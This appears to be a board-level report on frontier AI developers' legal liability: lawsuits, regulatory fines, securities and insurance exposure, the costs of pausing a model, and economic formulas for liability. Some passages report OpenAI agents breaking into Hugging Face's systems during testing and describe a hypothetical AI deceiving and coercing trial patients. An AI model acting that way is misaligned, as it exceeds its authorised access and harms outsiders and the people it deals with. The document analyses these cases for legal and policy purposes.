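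LASST also has to explain why it is entitled to sue, since the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says that responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the organisation had not spent the money merely to prepare for a lawsuit. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim and could seek compensation for its own losses.

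LASST wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing systems without authorisation and from engaging in unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. It cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law. Lotz reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. Such an order could restrict how the company trains and tests its next model, so a board should take it seriously even though it carries no payment.

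Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Florida, which had sued in June, asked a court in September for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT in the state. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked outside servers. Lotz reports that Florida also wanted the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Under such an order, the board could not decide for itself whether to continue.

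### Regulatory penalties

Fines are easier to estimate than damages because statutes set maximums. A regulator usually has to prove only that the company broke a rule, not that anyone was injured.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or file required safety documents, report serious incidents or follow the company's own safety framework; misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
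| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaking similar duties on safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the duties of companies that provide such models |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring |

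New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments reduced them. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law lets injured people sue under it.

The two state fines would hardly affect a frontier developer's decision. SB 53 deals with catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. EU fines rise with the company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, even if nobody was harmed.

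Ordinary consumer law could cost the company more than either state's AI law. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its law against unfair and deceptive practices, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. A violation can be wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted a misleading safety claim as one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. Judges have discretion and would be unlikely to award that much, but the company's lawyers would have to consider how a court might count violations.

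Congress might also create a new basis for liability. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) reported that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, a company in Hugging Face's position might no longer have to prove that anyone at the developer knew what the agents were doing. The draft has only one Republican backer, so a board paper should treat it as a possible future cost.

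### Securities suits

Buyers in a public share offering can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement was materially false or left out something important. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Their damages generally depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price they paid, and cannot exceed the offering price. If a developer sold $10 billion of shares and the shares lost a fifth of their value because of a concealed danger, the developer could owe about $2 billion.

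People who buy shares later usually sue under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. These suits are harder to win because the buyers must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly deceived investors, that they relied on the deception, and that it caused their loss.

With AI, much of the argument would be about when a worrying test result became something investors needed to know. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed by Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, said investors should look for disclosure of material safety incidents. Rolfes expected failures by AI agents to lead to legal liability, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. If so, even an incident that injures nobody could lower the share price and lead to a suit.

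Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including the danger that models might act harmfully without human intervention, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Detailed warnings make it harder for investors to claim they weren't warned, but they protect a company less if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning of possible privacy failures without disclosing a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer whose agents had already broken into outside systems would run a similar risk if it told investors only that such break-ins were possible.

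### Ordinary claims, catastrophes and insurance

Lawyers can roughly estimate the cost of claims that arrive regularly. Suppose a developer expects 40 injury suits a year and expects to pay $10 million in one out of every four. Its expected liability is $100 million a year, plus the cost of defending all 40 suits. These estimates will gradually become more accurate as suits settle.

Legal claims against an AI company are not independent, because millions of people use the same model. One bad version could produce hundreds of suits, and one ruling that chatbots are products could raise the value of every suit already in court. A year of low legal costs is therefore a weaker guide to the next one than it would be for a company with many unrelated products.

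Lawyers cannot estimate the cost of a catastrophe from past claims, because there have been hardly any such claims. Adding the expected cost of catastrophes to that of ordinary claims can also mislead directors. A one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage adds $1 billion to the total, but the company would either pay nothing or, since it cannot pay more than it has, go bankrupt. The lawyers would do better to list each catastrophe separately, with a range of probabilities and the assumptions behind them.

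Insurance works best for ordinary claims. A general liability policy usually pays damages for accidental injury and property damage, and the cost of defending the suit. Professional liability policies cover some of the losses that a company's mistakes cause its customers, and cyber policies cover some of the costs of security breaches. Directors' and officers' policies can cover securities suits. Each has limits, and none is likely to cover all the harm a powerful model might cause.

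Insurers also exclude deliberate wrongdoing. California law bars them from paying for a company's wilful acts, and the state's courts do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages. The evidence that makes a claim most expensive, such as proof that executives knew of a danger and ignored it, may therefore also leave the company uninsured for that claim.

Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 30 settlements of $10 million.

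Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 includes a warning, quoted by Nolan, that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. The warning is plausible, even though companies have reason to overstate risks in a prospectus because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit. Insurers can pay for a bad accident because most of their other customers do not have one at the same time, but a single attack using AI could hit thousands of insured businesses at once.

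The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry, as Kierans and colleagues explain. Victims are paid sooner and companies know the most they could owe, but somebody else must bear any damage above the cap. AI developers have no such cap, so their liability is limited only by what the company owns.

### Whether disclosing risks raises or lowers exposure

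A claimant may later show a jury any estimate the company made of its liability, along with the records of any safety test behind it. Some lawyers may therefore advise a company to write down as little as possible. Kierans and colleagues argue instead that thorough documentation and greater openness reduce a responsible developer's exposure. Records can show that the company looked for dangers, acted on what it found and met recognised standards.

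Their best evidence is research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that good governance records could significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This shows what experienced people expect, but not that companies with better records went on to pay less. Nuclear operators also have much more settled standards to document than AI developers do.

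The current suits give companies some reason to worry about recording or admitting risks. The plaintiffs in the GPT-4o cases rely on alleged internal warnings, and the attorneys general are using OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face against it. But the states' main complaint is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. An honest account of the risks would have given the states less to attack on that point. It would also help against claims that the company failed to warn users or misled investors.

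Keeping records secret gives a company limited protection from liability. Claimants can subpoena internal records, and whistleblowers may reveal them sooner. Companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but they cannot hide test results merely by sending them to a lawyer. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

The company's response to a warning probably affects its legal exposure more than whether it publishes the warning. If safety staff report a danger and the company delays the release to fix it, the report is evidence of care, but if the company releases the model anyway and gives no reason, the report may become the claimant's strongest evidence. Directors who decide to accept a risk should therefore have the company record why they thought the safeguards were adequate.

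In California, a claimant cannot use a company's fix after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, but courts do allow it as evidence in strict product liability cases. Withdrawing a dangerous model may therefore help some claimants prove a design defect. Leaving the model in use would still usually be unwise, because anyone it injured after that could show that the company already knew of the danger.

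## Estimating the opportunity and the cost of stopping

A board has to weigh the company's expected liability against what the company and the public would lose if it stopped the system. It can estimate much of the company's own loss from the company's contracts and accounts. The best figures for any frontier developer come from Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 and amended it in November. OpenAI is still private and does not file such accounts.

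### What a hold costs the company

A company that holds back a new model can keep selling its existing ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, less the cost of earning it. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a two-week hold would delay about $260 million in sales. Some customers would buy two weeks later, but the company could lose years of revenue from a customer who moved to a rival.

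Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company's revenue in the second quarter alone. A safety decision can also reduce sales even if it doesn't delay a model. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, and Nolan notes the company's warning that the resulting dispute may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

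Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much revenue a company loses by falling behind. Its revenue grew by about 47 per cent, after growing by about 145 per cent in the second quarter, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, attributes the slowdown partly to the models, writing that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But customers may also use AI less in summer, and no company can more than double its revenue every quarter for long, so directors shouldn't attribute the whole slowdown to a weaker model.

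Computing capacity is the largest fixed cost. By November Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investors' blog post. That is about $191 million a day, slightly more than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter. About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions, so Anthropic cannot easily get out of the remaining $680 billion or so.

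Anthropic owes most of these payments whether it stops or continues, so they should not be added to the cost of a hold. The hold wastes only the computing capacity it leaves idle. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, or about $54 million a day. At that rate, two weeks without any research would have left about $750 million of capacity idle, and less if the company had used some of it to serve customers or run safety tests. Anthropic was short of capacity at the time. A $5.0 billion charge for short-term computing largely explains its move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

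Anthropic could easily afford a short hold. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. A year-long hold would be far more dangerous, since the company says it must increase revenue rapidly to pay for the capacity it has reserved.

Figures for OpenAI are less complete. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. Those numbers are now old. Safety work can also delay a public offering as well as a model. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI can still sell shares to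 the public later, but until then it depends on private investors and lenders.

For a listed company, the fall in market value can be much larger than the lost sales. In October 2026, ahead of Anthropic's share offering, Tully put its anticipated valuation at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. A 1 per cent fall from the lower figure would be $18 billion, more than the company's revenue for the third quarter. Adding such a fall to the estimate of lost profits would be double-counting, because the share price already reflects the profits investors expect. The price might also recover quickly if investors decided that the hold had prevented an accident.

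A company can lose staff whether or not it pauses a system. Some researchers want to work on the strongest models and might leave during a long pause. Others leave because they think the company is moving too fast. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic over fears that AI would soon be out of control.

### Estimates by people who own shares

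The executives who prepare these figures, and many of the directors who review them, own shares in the company. If a pause cut the share price by 5 per cent, a director with $20 million of stock would lose $1 million. An exculpation clause, however, would normally excuse that director from damages for carelessly approving a release. An accident would also lower the share price, but stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much harm other people suffer.

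In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a trap, according to Quartz. Sharma asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, when a pause would hurt stockholders most.

Somebody without shares in the company should check estimates made by people who own them, though owning shares does not make an estimate dishonest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. That may make the directors more independent, but they still depend on managers for the sales forecast.

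### Benefits to everyone else

Developers also claim that stopping would harm the public. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and delaying AI development could cause other families similar losses. In cyber defence, developers claim that models can find and repair software flaws before attackers use them.

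Researchers have measured much narrower benefits. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and reported in 2025 that an AI assistant raised the number of problems the workers solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and repaired 43 of them. Both results come from models much weaker than today's. The results show that AI can be useful, but not how much one more model would add to those already on sale, which a board needs to know.

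A hold usually delays a benefit without destroying it. If a model would save 12,000 lives a year, holding it for a month would mean about 1,000 more deaths. This estimate assumes that no other model could do the same work and that nothing else is delaying the benefit. The second assumption is often wrong in medicine, because clinical trials take years however quickly a model proposes a drug.

The company receives only part of the value it creates. Competition pushes prices down, and Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to charge less. Many people also benefit without paying. If a bank uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair is safer. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of technological advances in the United States since 1948. If the same were true of AI,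 a model that earned its developer $1 billion in extra profit would be worth about $50 billion to society. But the 2 per cent is an average over many industries, and it could be far off for a handful of companies selling AI.

Directors of a public benefit corporation may count these wider benefits, such as curing diseases, and this can make the case for continuing look overwhelming. But then they should also count harm to outsiders, including harm for which no court would make the company pay.

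### The less careful rival

Some of the benefit and harm will occur anyway if somebody else builds a similar model. Companies often conclude that stopping would merely give the lead to a less careful rival. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic accepted that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but said it would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

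The argument depends on rivals being less careful and reaching the same ability soon, whatever the company does. It also depends on the company making the world safer by continuing, either by keeping a rival's model out of use or by influencing how the rival builds it. Being more careful than the rival does not by itself lower the total risk. Suppose a rival's model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the company's own has a 2 per cent chance. If the company stops, the total risk is 3 per cent. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the total is nearly 5 per cent. To bring it below 3 per cent, the company would have to displace the rival's model or cut the rival's risk to about 1 per cent.

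Anthropic argues that a leading company can change how the others behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei says the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Directors would need to know which effect is larger, and they can't determine that from anecdotes about recruitment.

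The argument that a rival would continue anyway is persuasive when the rival is only weeks behind, has weaker safeguards and would not join a pause. It is stronger still if the company would use its lead to repair software that the rival's model could later attack. It is much weaker when the company has a six-month lead and is considering a two-week hold. It is also weak when the danger comes from the company's own training and testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems before any release, and the possibility that another developer might be less careful would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face.

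A board that argues stopping may prevent little harm because a rival will soon release an equally good model cannot also claim that stopping would forfeit all of the model's benefits. If the rival's release is two months away, stopping will delay any cures by only about two months.

Without a further limit, the argument that a rival would be more dangerous can justify any risk. A 40 per cent chance of catastrophe looks acceptable if the alternative is a rival with a 50 per cent chance. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each one that continues gives the others another reason to continue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. A rival's directors could cite that claim as a reason to move faster.

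Directors can guard against this by setting a level of risk at which the company will stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That limit is very loose, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible and still be about to release a dangerous model.

### The September 2026 proposals

If rivals slowed down too, stopping would no longer give them the lead. In June, Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). The Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Some people doubted that Anthropic's support for a pause was sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving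 itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI's abilities because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

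Amodei proposed three measures short of halting training. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first measure immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators could weaken the argument that slowing down lets less careful rivals get ahead, because a company that wants to slow down could learn whether its competitors had done so too.

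Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all head competing developers, endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he accepts that safety measures have "significant costs" and says that slowing down will be worth it. Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed working through. These statements were important, but social media posts do not bind a company's board.

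Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, highlighted the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid to capture regulators or an election stunt. The challenge was reasonable, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training on its own in August.

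White reports that China's foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. Amodei had already conceded that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. They would have to guess the length of that lead when deciding how long to delay.

### The antitrust problem

Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without the government's support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release stronger models before June, their customers might wait longer for improvements than they would under competition. A court could treat this much like an agreement to limit output. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused, and the government can prosecute the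 most serious agreements as crimes.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1969 the government sued the main American carmakers, alleging they had agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, but their argument for a joint slowdown is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument.

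The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing incident reports or developing common tests restricts competition much less than setting a maximum speed of development. A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement with a competitor, and Congress could remove most of the difficulty by imposing the same limit on everyone. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is compatible with Amodei's warning, because Altman was talking about safety work in general and Amodei was talking about some forms of coordination. Directors considering a joint pause would have to add possible antitrust claims to the company's expected liability.

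### What has followed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Better controls might catch a dangerous model, but a company could adopt all of them and still develop new models as fast as before.

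Anthropic's prospectus followed on October 26. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position as admitting embedded evaluators on its own but taking further steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. This is consistent with Amodei's essay, which left limits on progress to a later, joint step. Anthropic could still hold back a model it considered dangerous, but investors have little reason to expect it to slow down generally while its rivals carry on.

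In November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI could take over its own development. Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators. Amodei also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If Anthropic's managers have recorded the losses from those decisions, the directors could use the figures to check the next estimate of losses from a hold.

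## Comparing the two sides: formulas and a worked example

A board can compare liability with opportunity directly once it has estimates of five quantities:

- V, the private gain, is the profit the company would make by continuing instead of stopping.
- B, the social gain, is the benefit to everyone, including the company.
- p is the probability that the system causes a particular catastrophe.
- H is the size of the harm if it does.
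- A, the reachable assets, is the most that victims could collect from the company and its insurers.

The company gains by continuing if V > p × min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. Society gains if B > p × H. Directors of an ordinary company will mostly make the first comparison, while those of a public benefit corporation may openly make the second as well.

### An invented case

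Suppose a company has trained a model and must decide whether to release it. In billions of dollars, V is 4, B is 20, A is 100 and H is 5,000. The probability of the catastrophe is 1 per cent.

The company's expected liability is 1 per cent of 100, or 1, so the company expects a net gain of 3. The expected harm is 1 per cent of 5,000, or 50, so the expected net loss to society is 30. The company will continue, although society would be better off if it stopped.

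Dividing each side's gain by its possible loss gives the probability of loss at which it breaks even. This is 4 per cent for the company (4 ÷ 100) and 0.4 per cent for society (20 ÷ 5,000). If the true probability lies between these figures, directors can estimate it correctly and still release a model that society would want them to stop.

Now suppose the safety staff propose a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. The delay would cost the company 1 and society 2. The test has a 0.8 per cent chance of revealing a danger, in which case the company abandons the model. Otherwise the company releases it, which leaves a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

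| Choice | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the test | 4 − 1 = 3 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Abandon the model | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then release if the model passes | 3.97 − 0.2 − 1 ≈ 2.8 | 19.84 − 10 − 2 ≈ 7.8 |

The test turns a release that society should refuse into one it should welcome. But it costs the company 1 and saves it 0.8 in expected liability, so the company loses about 0.2. Capped liability therefore makes the company too willing to release the model and less motivated to find out whether the model is dangerous.

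The example assumes that the company and society keep their gains even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe wiped out the gains, the company's result without the test would fall only from 3 to 2.96 and society's from −30 to −30.2. The other assumptions matter more: that the harm is all or nothing, that the victims win in court and collect everything the company has, and that both sides treat a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1. The figures for B and H must also count only what continuing would change, which may be less than it seems if a rival is about to release a similar model.

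### The judgment-proof problem

The company and society disagree because the company ignores harm it could never pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a possible $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

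In Shavell's model, the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as spending on care, x, rises. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × H, where H is the harm an accident would cause. A company that can lose only A, an amount less than H, minimises x + p(x) × A instead, so it spends too little on care, or nothing if A is small enough.

The problem is milder when the company is liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, the test in the invented case would reduce expected liability from 1 to 0.2. Under a negligence rule, the test could reduce it to zero if courts accepted the test as reasonable care. The company would then choose to test once its reachable assets passed about $103 billion, instead of about $129 billion under strict liability. But the company would pay nothing towards the remaining expected harm of 10.

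Whether real frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses damages of about $20 billion as a practical test. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share offering, so it could have paid that much, but not $5 trillion. In a bankruptcy, the victims might have had to share its money with the suppliers of its computing capacity.

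But stockholders of a very valuable company can lose more than A, because bankruptcy would also destroy the value of its future profits. If the shares were worth $1.8 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would cost stockholders an expected $18 billion. That is more than the expected gain of $4 billion, so they would want the company to stop. This deterrent is weaker if they expect victims to lose in court or the government to rescue the company.

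A judgment-proof company ignores benefits to other people as well as harm it could not pay for, so it is not always too willing to continue. It is too willing when A/H, the share of the harm it could pay for, is smaller than V/B, the share of the gain it keeps. In the example, A/H is 2 per cent and V/B is 20 per cent. If the company kept only 2 per cent of the social gain, which is William Nordhaus's estimate for past innovations, V would be 0.4 and the company would break even at the same probability as society. The two errors would then cancel, but this cannot be relied on.

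The usual remedies try to make the company bear more of the cost of the harm. If the law required insurance for the full $5 trillion, and some insurer could provide it, a fair premium would be 50 and the company would not release the untested model. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can reduce care if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, because the company no longer risks its own assets. A frontier developer's insurer would therefore need to see the developer's test results.

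The law could instead require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it may take the risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this can exclude companies that ought to be allowed to proceed. A rule that developers must hold $5 trillion would stop every release, even one with a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe and an expected harm of only $0.5 billion.

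A post on Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) suggests making rival developers jointly pay the damages that one of them cannot, with riskier companies paying more. Victims would recover more, but a careless company would still lose no more than its own assets, so the scheme would make it more careful only if its rivals could monitor and pressure it. By contrast, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) favours a cap on liability, partly because AI benefits outsiders, which is a reason to keep insurance affordable.

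### The Learned Hand test

A court deciding whether a company was negligent can use the full harm, H, even if the company could never pay it. The best-known formula for negligence comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was on board to call for help.

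Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability (P) that the barge would break away, the injury (L) it would then do, and the burden (B) of taking precautions. The owner is liable if B < PL, where B is the burden, not the social gain. Hand found that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

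In the invented case, the test costs society 2 and prevents an expected harm of 40, so a company that skipped it would clearly be negligent. Even if the board and the court agreed on every probability, they could still disagree about the test, because the board counts a loss of at most 100 and the court counts 5,000.

Modern economists apply the formula to each additional precaution. A second test that cost another 2 and caught half of the remaining dangerous systems would prevent an expected harm of 5, so the company should run that too. A third would prevent 2.5, but a fourth would prevent only 1.25, less than its cost, so a careful company could stop after the third. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differed somewhat from this version.

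Courts are much less likely to apply the formula to the decision to continue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that claimants must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented their injury. Under current American law, deciding not to build or deploy the system does not count as such a step. A company that ran every sensible test could therefore release a model whose expected harm far exceeds its benefits without being negligent.

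### Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. This is meant to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes an AI system that has to recruit patients for a risky drug trial. It deceives or coerces some of them into joining, and they fall ill and sue. If releasing that system had carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, spread across claims of this kind. Each claimant would receive:

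S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from accidents too large for anyone to collect damages. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total harm the company could be expected to compensate. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if measures that halved the injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only a tenth. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of E<sub>P</sub> over all compensable injuries.

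In the invented case, N is 1 per cent of the $4,900 billion that the company could not pay, or $49 billion. If the compensable harm equalled its average value, E<sub>P</sub>, a claimant who suffered 1 per cent of it would receive $490 million in punitive damages. The company would expect to pay $50 billion in total, including $1 billion in expected liability for the catastrophe itself, which equals the whole expected harm. The proposal replaces a small chance of liability that the company could not pay with a likely liability that it can afford.

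The formula works only if smaller accidents are common. If they happened only one time in ten, the punitive damages for each one would have to reach 490, almost five times what the company owns. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability is less effective against uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula is meant to discourage this by awarding the most damages when the same precautions reduce both risks.

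Existing law is a larger obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not occur. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards exceeding nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accidents in the example caused $500 million of harm, punitive damages of $49 billion would be 98 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. In a notice for a February talk, Harvard College (2026) lists the parts of his framework as strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

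The proposal could also make a company too cautious. Suppose the company in the example had to pay for all the expected harm. If it ran the test and released a model that passed, it would expect to lose about 7, because it would bear the remaining harm of 10 but keep only a fifth of the social gain. It would abandon the model, and society would miss out on a gain of 7.8. A government that adopted the proposal might therefore have to subsidise testing or pay for some of the wider benefits.

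### The value of waiting

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil said that a company that saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should wait, perhaps six months, for better tools. Economists have studied a similar choice in ordinary investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of what the company would learn by waiting.

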